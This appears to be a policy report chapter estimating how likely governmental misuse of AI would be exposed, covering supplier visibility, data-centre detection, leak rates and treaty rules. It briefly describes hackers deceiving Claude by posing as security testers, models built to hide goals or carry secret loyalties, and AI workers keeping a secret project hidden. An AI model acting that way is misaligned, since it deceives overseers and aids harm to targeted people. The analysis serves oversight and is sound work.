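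Nobody has shown that using Claude in the raid was misuse, though many Democrats called the raid itself lawless. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but neither appears in the reports from Caracas.

The 41-day delay is also a poor guide to how soon a secret programme would become public. Reporters already knew about the raid, so they could ask which tools the soldiers had used. L. Britt Snider had no such starting point when he began looking into the NSA in 1975.

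### What Anthropic could see

If AI companies could watch how agencies used their models, they might be among the best-placed witnesses to misuse. In February, Anthropic appeared to be able to do this. Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* quoted an unnamed source who said the company had visibility into both classified and unclassified use and was confident that all of it complied with its policy.

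In April Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models once the military had deployed them, no technical control over them and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* reported.

The April filing is much more credible. Anthropic had a motive to make the argument, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to interfere with military operations, but the government had every reason to dispute the point and eventually accepted it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in a parallel case, treats it as undisputed that Anthropic "does not have direct visibility into how DoW uses its model". DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The source in February may have had information from partners in mind, or may have been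 wrong.

According to the court's order, the military also used a special version of Claude, called Claude Gov, which gave each request a risk score. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitoring could not block anything. The contract banned mass surveillance, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban. In February a source told Axios that the company was confident the military had complied, but Anthropic cannot have based that confidence on reading the military's requests. A similar assurance from any supplier to a secret programme would deserve little weight unless the supplier explained how it had checked.

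Built-in refusals gave the company some influence before delivery. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Only the user learns from a refusal that something is wrong. An agency whose requests are refused can ask for a more permissive model or change supplier.

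### What happened when a supplier set conditions

The contract dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to drop those too. He said other vendors had never raised such concerns. On 27 February he announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

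Two courts disagreed about whether this was legal. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. An appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view. The judges noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not the company's opinions.

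The majority's reasoning makes sense from a commander's position, since a tool that refuses a request during an operation could lead to deaths. But the ruling probably makes suppliers less useful as witnesses. A company now knows that if it asks how an agency is using its model, or insists on conditions, it could lose the business of that agency and of other military contractors. This gives it a commercial reason not to ask, as the telegraph companies had in SHAMROCK.

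Hegseth had also ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Under such a contract, a supplier that discovered mass surveillance could object only by arguing that it was illegal. Officials could answer with a classified legal opinion that the supplier had no right to read.

Governments can also ask AI companies to keep their own research secret. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to restrict further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

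There may be good reasons for caution, since publishing a way to break widely used encryption could harm many people. The NSA's request is not evidence of misuse, but it shows how AI research could end up in a compartment, known to a handful of people at two companies and one agency. If an agency used such a weakness to read messages copied from a cable, it would leave nothing on the victims' devices for a security company to find. The date of the request is not public, so the delay before it came to light can't be compared with the delays in the other cases.

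### What AI companies report about hackers

AI companies can see much more when a government uses their ordinary commercial services. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on some Claude accounts. Two months later, on 13 November, it published a report attributing the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people mainly chose the targets and approved the important steps. The hackers had persuaded Claude to cooperate by saying they worked for a security company and were testing defences.

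Anthropic published its report two months after discovering the hacking, which was fast compared with the three years Symantec took to report on Longhorn. Anthropic could act quickly because the hackers were working on its own servers, where it could read their requests. But it published less evidence than Mandiant did on Unit 61398. Anthropic released no technical indicators that other companies could use to look for the same group, and outside researchers complained about this.

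Such reports can expose surveillance as well as hacking. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. Some users had asked ChatGPT to help plan tools for monitoring people, including one for tracking the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The evidence was in the requests themselves, and a security company would have struggled to discover it because there was not yet any malware or any victim's computer to examine.

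The companies see only what runs on their own systems. Their logs don't cover a government that runs its own copy of a model on a classified network, as the dispute over Claude Gov established, or a group that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines. The public therefore learns from the companies' reports mostly about governments that have to use a foreign company's product under a false identity. Members of a frontier AI club would have their own private access, so their misuse would be almost the last thing to appear in such a report, even if the companies were willing to publish it.

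AI companies may also be unwilling to disclose that a government is using their models for a secret programme. Google reported in January 2025 that state-backed hackers from more than twenty countries had used its Gemini models, but it concentrated on China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. That focus may accurately reflect who misuses American AI services, but it could also arise if companies were slower to report on friendly governments. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the companies' data.

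### AI in malware analysis and break-ins

Security companies could use AI to find old operations that have gone unrecognised, as fast16 did until 2026. Taking an unfamiliar program apart requires a skilled person and a lot of time. If AI makes this work much faster and easier, researchers could examine millions of stored files that nobody has had time to study.

Early results from using AI to analyse malware were mixed. In August 2025 Microsoft described Project Ire, an AI system that takes unknown programs apart without human help. The company tested it on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated tools could not classify. Almost nine in ten of the files it flagged as malicious were malicious, but it caught only about a quarter of the malware in the set. AI tools were also wrong about fast16 early in 2026. AI systems have been improving quickly, so a good analyst can probably do more with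 them now than these results suggest.

AI can also help attackers avoid being identified. A model can write new code for every target, which leaves analysts less shared code to link break-ins. A system that carries out the attack itself also lacks the nicknames and Facebook accounts that gave away Unit 61398's hackers. It may leave other recognisable patterns, but analysts would need to learn what they are, and two governments using the same model might leave similar traces. AI could therefore make it harder to tell who was responsible for an attack, even while making attacks easier to discover.

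AI that can break into well-defended networks could expose secret programmes more directly. In April Axios reported that the heads of American agencies were rushing to protect their systems against attacks using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at hacking. If such models spread, thieves may be able to steal an agency's AI logs as well as its hacking tools.

Many of the people able to carry out such thefts work for governments, which usually keep quiet about what they obtain, as the groups Buckeye and APT31 did with the NSA's tools. More thefts would lead to more exposure only if some of the thieves wanted publicity.

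### Finding hidden data centres

A secret AI programme also needs computers, and large ones are hard to hide. Researchers have studied how to find them in case governments sign a treaty that limits AI development. Most of their estimates measure computing power in Nvidia H100 chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of these chips draw about 130 megawatts.

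*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) brings much of this work together. It uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

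An observer may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. A company may own chips in dozens of places, and a government could take over some of them without changing the ownership records.

Satellites help identify the largest data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a fairly small building. Smaller data centres are harder to spot because they need only the kind of cooling found on ordinary buildings.

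| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | What can be seen from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual on a building this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In a test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres with fewer than 10,000 chips are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

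A government could also take steps to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might power a site without using the public grid.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state might completely conceal a finished data centre on the seabed, even a very large one. Satellites would be more likely to detect the construction work or the maintenance ships, which would be needed because large training runs still require a lot of hands-on repair. Underground sites are easier to maintain and may be easier to detect once running, but their builders could pass off the excavation as mining.

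Builders, electricians and chip suppliers would all know something about a hidden data centre that satellites might have missed, although small sites need few of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programmes among the measures that states could set up soonest, since they need no new technology. But the paper adds that it is unclear how well these programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a secret project has and how loyal they are. Automation could let a government use fewer accomplices and choose the most loyal.

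### Why finding the computers is not enough

Even if a government declared every data centre it had, an inspector who counted the chips would not know what they were used for. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, look for new medicines or search intercepted emails for the names of protesters. In each case the building looks the same from outside and uses roughly the same amount of power. An agency that wanted to misuse AI would have little reason to build a secret data centre when it could run the work in an official one.

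Records of who owns AI chips cannot show whether a secret programme is using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers ownership, not use, and notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they work with. A separate project, *AI Chip Users*, estimates how much computing power the largest developers use for research, training and running their models. Even those estimates would not show what a particular customer was asking a model to do.

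Surveillance may also need surprisingly few chips. Suppose 250 million people each spend ten minutes a day on the phone. Since each call involves two people, that is 1.25 billion minutes of conversation a day. At 150 words a minute, the transcripts would contain about 190 billion words, or 250 billion tokens (the word fragments that AI models read), which is 2.9 million tokens a second on average. If one chip could read 3,000 tokens a second, about 1,000 chips could read every call in the country as it was made.

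The number of chips could easily be several times higher or lower, depending on the model, and transcribing speech would require more. But a thousand chips would use about a megawatt, well below the size at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. Watching a few hundred activists would take a tiny fraction of that. Training a frontier model needs far more computing power, so searching for hidden data centres protects much better against secret AI development than against the misuse of an existing model.

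Baker and colleagues write that inspectors would have to check three separate things, namely that no large data centres were hidden, that all the work in the known ones was accounted for, and that the declared work was what the operator said it was. They suggest doing this with chips that record their own activity, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. Many of these technologies do not exist yet, and they expect that states could get around them until researchers have made substantial progress. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which could leave out the surveillance system in the example above.

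Better monitoring would still leave open whether an agency was using a model lawfully. Inspectors might find that a data centre was running an approved model on a large collection of text messages. To decide whether that was misuse, they would need to know whose messages they were, how the agency had obtained them and which law it relied on. A government might let foreign inspectors confirm which model it was running, but it would be far more reluctant to show them its intelligence targets.

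## Would misuse by a frontier AI club become known, and through whom?

Past programmes offer enough evidence to estimate roughly how likely a club's misuse is to come to light. The estimate below is this report's own judgement and covers four kinds of misuse: mass surveillance of a member's own people, AI-run intrusions into non-members' networks, secret AI development beyond agreed limits, and hidden faults in AI that members supply to non-members.

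### From past delays to a yearly rate

The total yearly leak rate is the sum of the rates for each exposure route. If the total is r, the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − exp(−r × t). At 5 percent a year, for example, the chance of exposure within five years is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22 percent. A total rate of 5 to 20 percent a year gives a 5 to 18 percent chance of exposure within one year, 22 to 63 percent within five, and 63 to 98 percent within twenty.

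The simplest estimate of the exposure rate, the number of exposures divided by the total years the programmes stayed secret, is too high because of truncation. For the eleven programmes that began in 2000 or later, it is nearly 12 percent a year, compared with about 4 percent in the earlier estimate that allowed for truncation. The correction is much smaller for the older programmes.

The ranges below start from the simple rate, allow for undiscovered programmes and then adjust for what AI is likely to change. The adjustment for AI is mostly guesswork.

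### Mass surveillance of a member's own people

Seven of the eighteen programmes compared earlier were aimed largely at the sponsoring country's own people: SHAMROCK, HTLINGUAL, COINTELPRO, CHAOS, MINARET, Section 94 and Stellar Wind. Their years of secrecy add up to about 99, which gives a simple exposure rate of 7 percent a year. Insiders and reporters account for 3 percentage points of this, official inquiries for 2, and stolen documents and a government's admission for 1 each.

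An agency that used AI to run such a programme would still need lawyers to authorise it, administrators to run the computers and people at phone companies to supply the data. Perhaps 100 to 1,000 people could notice misuse, compared with the 3,033 whom the NSA had cleared for Stellar Wind by 2007. The most likely source is an administrator or a lawyer. The most convincing evidence would be a court order, or a log showing which official searched for whom and when.

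A reasonable range for the chance of exposure is 3 to 10 percent a year. The low end allows for undiscovered programmes and smaller staffs. The high end is above the simple rate because a complete AI log would be valuable to thieves, and a state excluded from the club might want to publish one it had stolen.

### AI-run intrusions into non-members' networks

Security companies exposed all seven hacking programmes in the comparison, after a combined 58 years of secrecy. Seven exposures in 58 years is a simple rate of 12 percent a year, the highest of the four kinds of programme.

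A few dozen people could probably run a large intrusion campaign if AI did as much of the work as in the Chinese operation that Anthropic reported in 2025. With so few people able to leak it, a security company in a non-member country would be the most likely to expose the campaign, using traces on victims' machines. AI will help both these companies and the attackers, and it isn't clear which it will help more. The estimated 5 to 20 percent chance of exposure each year allows for either outcome.

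Proving misuse would be harder than finding the intrusion. Outsiders might conclude from malware samples and server addresses that a member was responsible, but proving that the attack broke the club's rules would also require internal records showing who had approved it.

### Secret development beyond agreed limits

None of the eighteen programmes resembles a secret AI project, so this range depends more on judgement. A large project is easiest to notice while it is being built. For data centres on the seabed, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* recommends watching the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of other data centre suppliers too.

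Research is easier to hide than construction. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method could reliably find every computer cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so pushing the frontier would eventually take more chips.

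Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways of finding covert projects. Today, a large project would probably involve at least several hundred people, including construction workers, but AI systems could take over much of the research. Outsiders would want a location that inspectors could visit, along with purchase records or training logs. For a project with 100,000 chips or more, a 5 to 20 percent chance of discovery each year seems reasonable. The chance could be much lower for a project with a few hundred chips and a loyal staff.

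### Hidden faults in AI supplied to non-members

A member could supply a foreign ministry with an AI model that worked well except in certain situations. It might write insecure code for one customer or give slightly wrong answers about weapons design, much as fast16 altered simulation results.

Forethought warns of a related danger, secret loyalties. Without any other person knowing, a company's chief executive could tell AI workers to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then pass it on to their successors. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them. Such loyalties could be very hard to detect.

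Crypto AG and BULLRUN are the closest precedents. Insiders exposed both, after a combined 37 years of secrecy. Two exposures in 37 years is a simple rate of about 5 percent a year. An agency might need only about ten people to plant a fault in an AI model, so insiders would be less likely to expose it. Customers and independent researchers could find the fault by testing, especially if they had their own copy of the model. If the model ran on the supplier's computers, they could not be sure they were testing the version the ministry used.

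The best technical evidence would be an input that reliably triggered the fault in a copy that several laboratories could examine. The supplier could still call the fault an ordinary bug, so proof of intent would probably have to come from an insider or a document. The estimated chance that such misuse would become known is 2 to 8 percent a year.

### The chances over one, five and twenty years

| Misuse | Likeliest route | Rate per year | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
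|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance at home | Insider | 3 to 10% | 3 to 10% | 14 to 39% | 45 to 86% |
| Intrusions abroad | Security company | 5 to 20% | 5 to 18% | 22 to 63% | 63 to 98% |
| Large secret AI project | Insider or foreign intelligence | 5 to 20% | 5 to 18% | 22 to 63% | 63 to 98% |
| Hidden faults in supplied AI | Insider, or a researcher testing the model | 2 to 8% | 2 to 8% | 10 to 33% | 33 to 80% |

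All four kinds of misuse are more likely than not to stay secret for the first year. It is uncertain whether intrusions and large projects would still be secret after five years, but domestic surveillance and hidden faults probably would be. The figures are for exposure, and confirmation could take much longer.

These figures also apply to one programme at a time. If a club had five independent programmes, each with an exposure rate of 5 percent a year, the chance that at least one came out within five years would be 71 percent. One exposure can lead to others, as Hersh's article on the CIA eventually led investigators to SHAMROCK.

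### How much insiders and suppliers matter

The surveillance estimate can show which assumptions matter most. Suppose each person in a position to notice has a 30 in a million chance of exposing the programme each year, half the figure Grimes's method gives for Stellar Wind with the 2007 headcount. With 1,000 such people, insiders add 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of exposure. Suppose all other routes together add another 3 points, slightly less than the 4 in the historical record.

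An AI supplier that could see how the agency used its model, and was sometimes willing to report misuse, might add 3 percent. No past case supports this last figure. The table gives the resulting chance of exposure within five years.

| People in a position to notice | Supplier cannot see use | Supplier can see use and sometimes reports misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 45% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 36% |
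| 100 | 15% | 27% |

The number of insiders affects the chance of exposure most. An agency that used automation to shrink from 3,000 people to 100 would cut that chance by two thirds. Supplier access matters most when there are few insiders, since it nearly doubles the chance of exposure in the bottom row.

The table may overstate the chance that small programmes are exposed, because the other routes often depend on insiders too. Snider learned how SHAMROCK worked only when Louis Tordella agreed to talk. For a programme of 100 people, if the chance of exposure through the other routes also fell to 1 percent a year and the supplier saw nothing, the chance of exposure within five years would be only about 6 percent.

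Access would also achieve little without a willingness to speak, which the telegraph companies in SHAMROCK never showed.

### What others have estimated

The most detailed published estimates of hidden AI capacity accompany *AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the scenario's writers give the recommended plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

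In the scenario, each side becomes confident within a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power. Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more precise figure from one of the scenario's supplements. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent (an 80 percent range) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

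These figures describe how much a government could hide, but not for how long. They are still worrying, because an inspection system could meet the scenario's standard and miss a great deal of surveillance. 1.5 million chips is about 1,500 times the earlier estimate of the number needed to read a whole country's phone calls.

The scenario is more reassuring about secret development, because outsiders would have a fair chance of discovering the project in time. Alexander reports the team's calculation that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. At a leak rate of 5 to 20 percent a year, the chance of exposure within ten years is 39 to 86 percent.

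Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about this. One proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, and thought espionage would then be more than 70 percent likely to uncover any covert project. The reader gave no time limit, but 70 percent within five years would mean a rate of 24 percent a year, above the range used here, and 70 percent within ten years would mean 12 percent. Another reader argued that if researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, the US and Chinese governments could both run such systems in secret. The two readers make different assumptions about how much computing power a dangerous project would need.

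*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a company that hides what it is doing with computers whose existence is public. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly improve AI until they surpass people in every important field. The post calls a secret one "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

Its main argument is that AI workers can keep secrets better than people. A company can record everything AI workers do, erase their memories and prevent them from leaving. It could move junior researchers to other projects to avoid a sudden wave of departures that would attract attention, and use AI to watch the remaining staff for signs of whistleblowing. A few scientists could then direct thousands of AI workers.

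The post also lists reasons secrecy might fail, including foreign spies, the need to raise money and the size of the data centres. The last seems a weak safeguard, since the public would already know about the data centres.

Even an employee who spoke out might not be believed, since people already hear many exaggerated claims about AI. A commenter suggested that a whistleblower would need logs, research produced by the AI or a large collection of internal messages. The commenter also said a company could spread false leaks in advance so that the public would ignore a true one. The post's writer became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers after the discussion.

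AI 2040 and the post reach different conclusions partly because they consider different observers. In AI 2040, a rival government is searching for hidden chips and has the right to inspect. In the post, the public and perhaps much of the government have no such access. A club without outside inspectors would be closer to the post's scenario.

### Can the past predict a new technology?

The programmes in the historical comparison relied on telegrams, phone calls and conventional malware, so the time they took to come to light may be a poor guide to AI misuse. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap and spread large amounts of false information, and concludes that human sources will become more important. But it also suggests that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where a spy will meet a source,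 which would make sources harder to recruit and keep.

The objection is a good reason to widen the ranges. If AI cut the exposure rates for intrusions and large projects to a third, the chance of exposure within five years would be 8 to 28 percent. If AI tripled them, it would be 53 to 95 percent. If both are possible, the historical cases barely narrow the answer.

But some of the historical pattern has little to do with technology. Partners kept quiet about Crypto AG because they benefited from it, and overseers kept quiet about phone records because the law required it. AI doesn't change either motive, so it is probably easier to predict which routes will matter most than how often each will expose misuse.

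### When five years is too late

Even after five years, exposure would help people who were still under surveillance. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records almost fourteen years after it began. A foreign ministry that learned of a hidden fault could replace the model, but it could not undo decisions it had already made with the model's help.

Secret development is different because, as *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out, the critical period might last only a few months, and most of the visible construction would be finished before it began. At an exposure rate of 5 to 20 percent a year, the chance of exposure within six months is 2 to 10 percent. A 50 percent chance would require a rate of about 139 percent a year, seven times the top of the range. If the critical period could last only months, a club would need inspectors on site from the beginning,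 because leaks would almost certainly come too late.

Late exposure can still deter officials who expect to be in public life when it happens. Fear of exposure may have helped end SHAMROCK. The prospect of exposure would probably deter leaders less if they expected the secret project to put them beyond anyone's control.

### What treaty drafts propose

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Seven include inspectors at data centres, and five include whistleblower protections.

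*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require governments to report suspected violations and would set up a hotline between leaders. It would also protect people who report unlawful or dangerous AI development to "the State or a trusted international entity". The international option is essential if the person's own government is responsible for the misuse.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, so a surveillance system with 1,000 chips would have to run in a facility that inspectors monitor. But the inspectors might miss the surveillance, because their main task would be to stop forbidden training and research, and the draft allows the continued use of existing models.

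AI 2040's main plan has the same gap. By Hamamoto's account, the plan would make almost all AI research public but keep the use of finished models private. Open research would make it much harder to plant a hidden loyalty in a model or develop a forbidden model in secret, but it would do little to reveal surveillance or hacking. Privacy is a reasonable aim, since most users are not governments, but a club that wanted to detect misuse by governments would need separate rules for them.

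### Club rules that would speed exposure

The most useful rule would let insiders report misuse to a shared body that included non-members. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends regular reports, emergency channels and formal ways for staff to dissent. These internal channels could correct mistakes, but the American experience suggests they seldom inform the public. The shared body could publish its conclusions without the secret evidence behind them. Its rules would have to name surveillance and unauthorised hacking as violations, and protect people who reported them as well as those who reported forbidden development. AI 2040 includes cash and legal amnesty for people who reveal hidden chips, and a club could offer the same to people who reveal misuse.

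Members would object that a wider reporting channel could expose lawful intelligence operations. They might accept one if staff could report only certain kinds of misuse and the body's inspectors could see only the records relevant to a complaint.

Open logs would help an inspector find misuse even if nobody complained. Scher suggests that organisations could keep a cryptographically signed record of their software code, which would make later changes easy to detect. A club could keep a similar record of government requests to an AI model. Scher regards records disclosed on request as easier to introduce than permanent auditors but weaker as evidence, since an organisation may leave something out. Permanent auditors have a precedent in the inspectors that the United States has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

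Governments also have to use their right to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has done so. Routine inspections may work better, because no government has to accuse another to start one.

Software could also screen the requests that officials send to a model. Scher proposes such screening to detect forbidden research, and it could detect domestic surveillance too. But he warns that this monitoring could become a tool for repression. Inspectors could reduce that danger by screening only government accounts and keeping the results from the agencies.

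Having several AI suppliers would create more witnesses, and researchers who suspected a hidden fault could compare the suppliers' models. But an agency could also choose whichever company asked the fewest questions. The club would need to give every supplier the same access to usage records and the same duty to report, and to stop members from punishing a supplier for reporting. In the surveillance example, a programme with 100 insiders and no supplier access has a 15 percent chance of exposure within five years. If these rules together added a 6 percent chance of exposure each year, the five-year chance would rise to 37 percent.

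Models could be designed to refuse some misuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests training AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, and describes this as probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. For inspectors to learn of a refusal, the club would also have to send them a record of it, since otherwise only the user would know.

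Excluded states could monitor AI computing power themselves, without waiting for the club to adopt any of these rules. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways of doing this, and other governments could follow the same advice.
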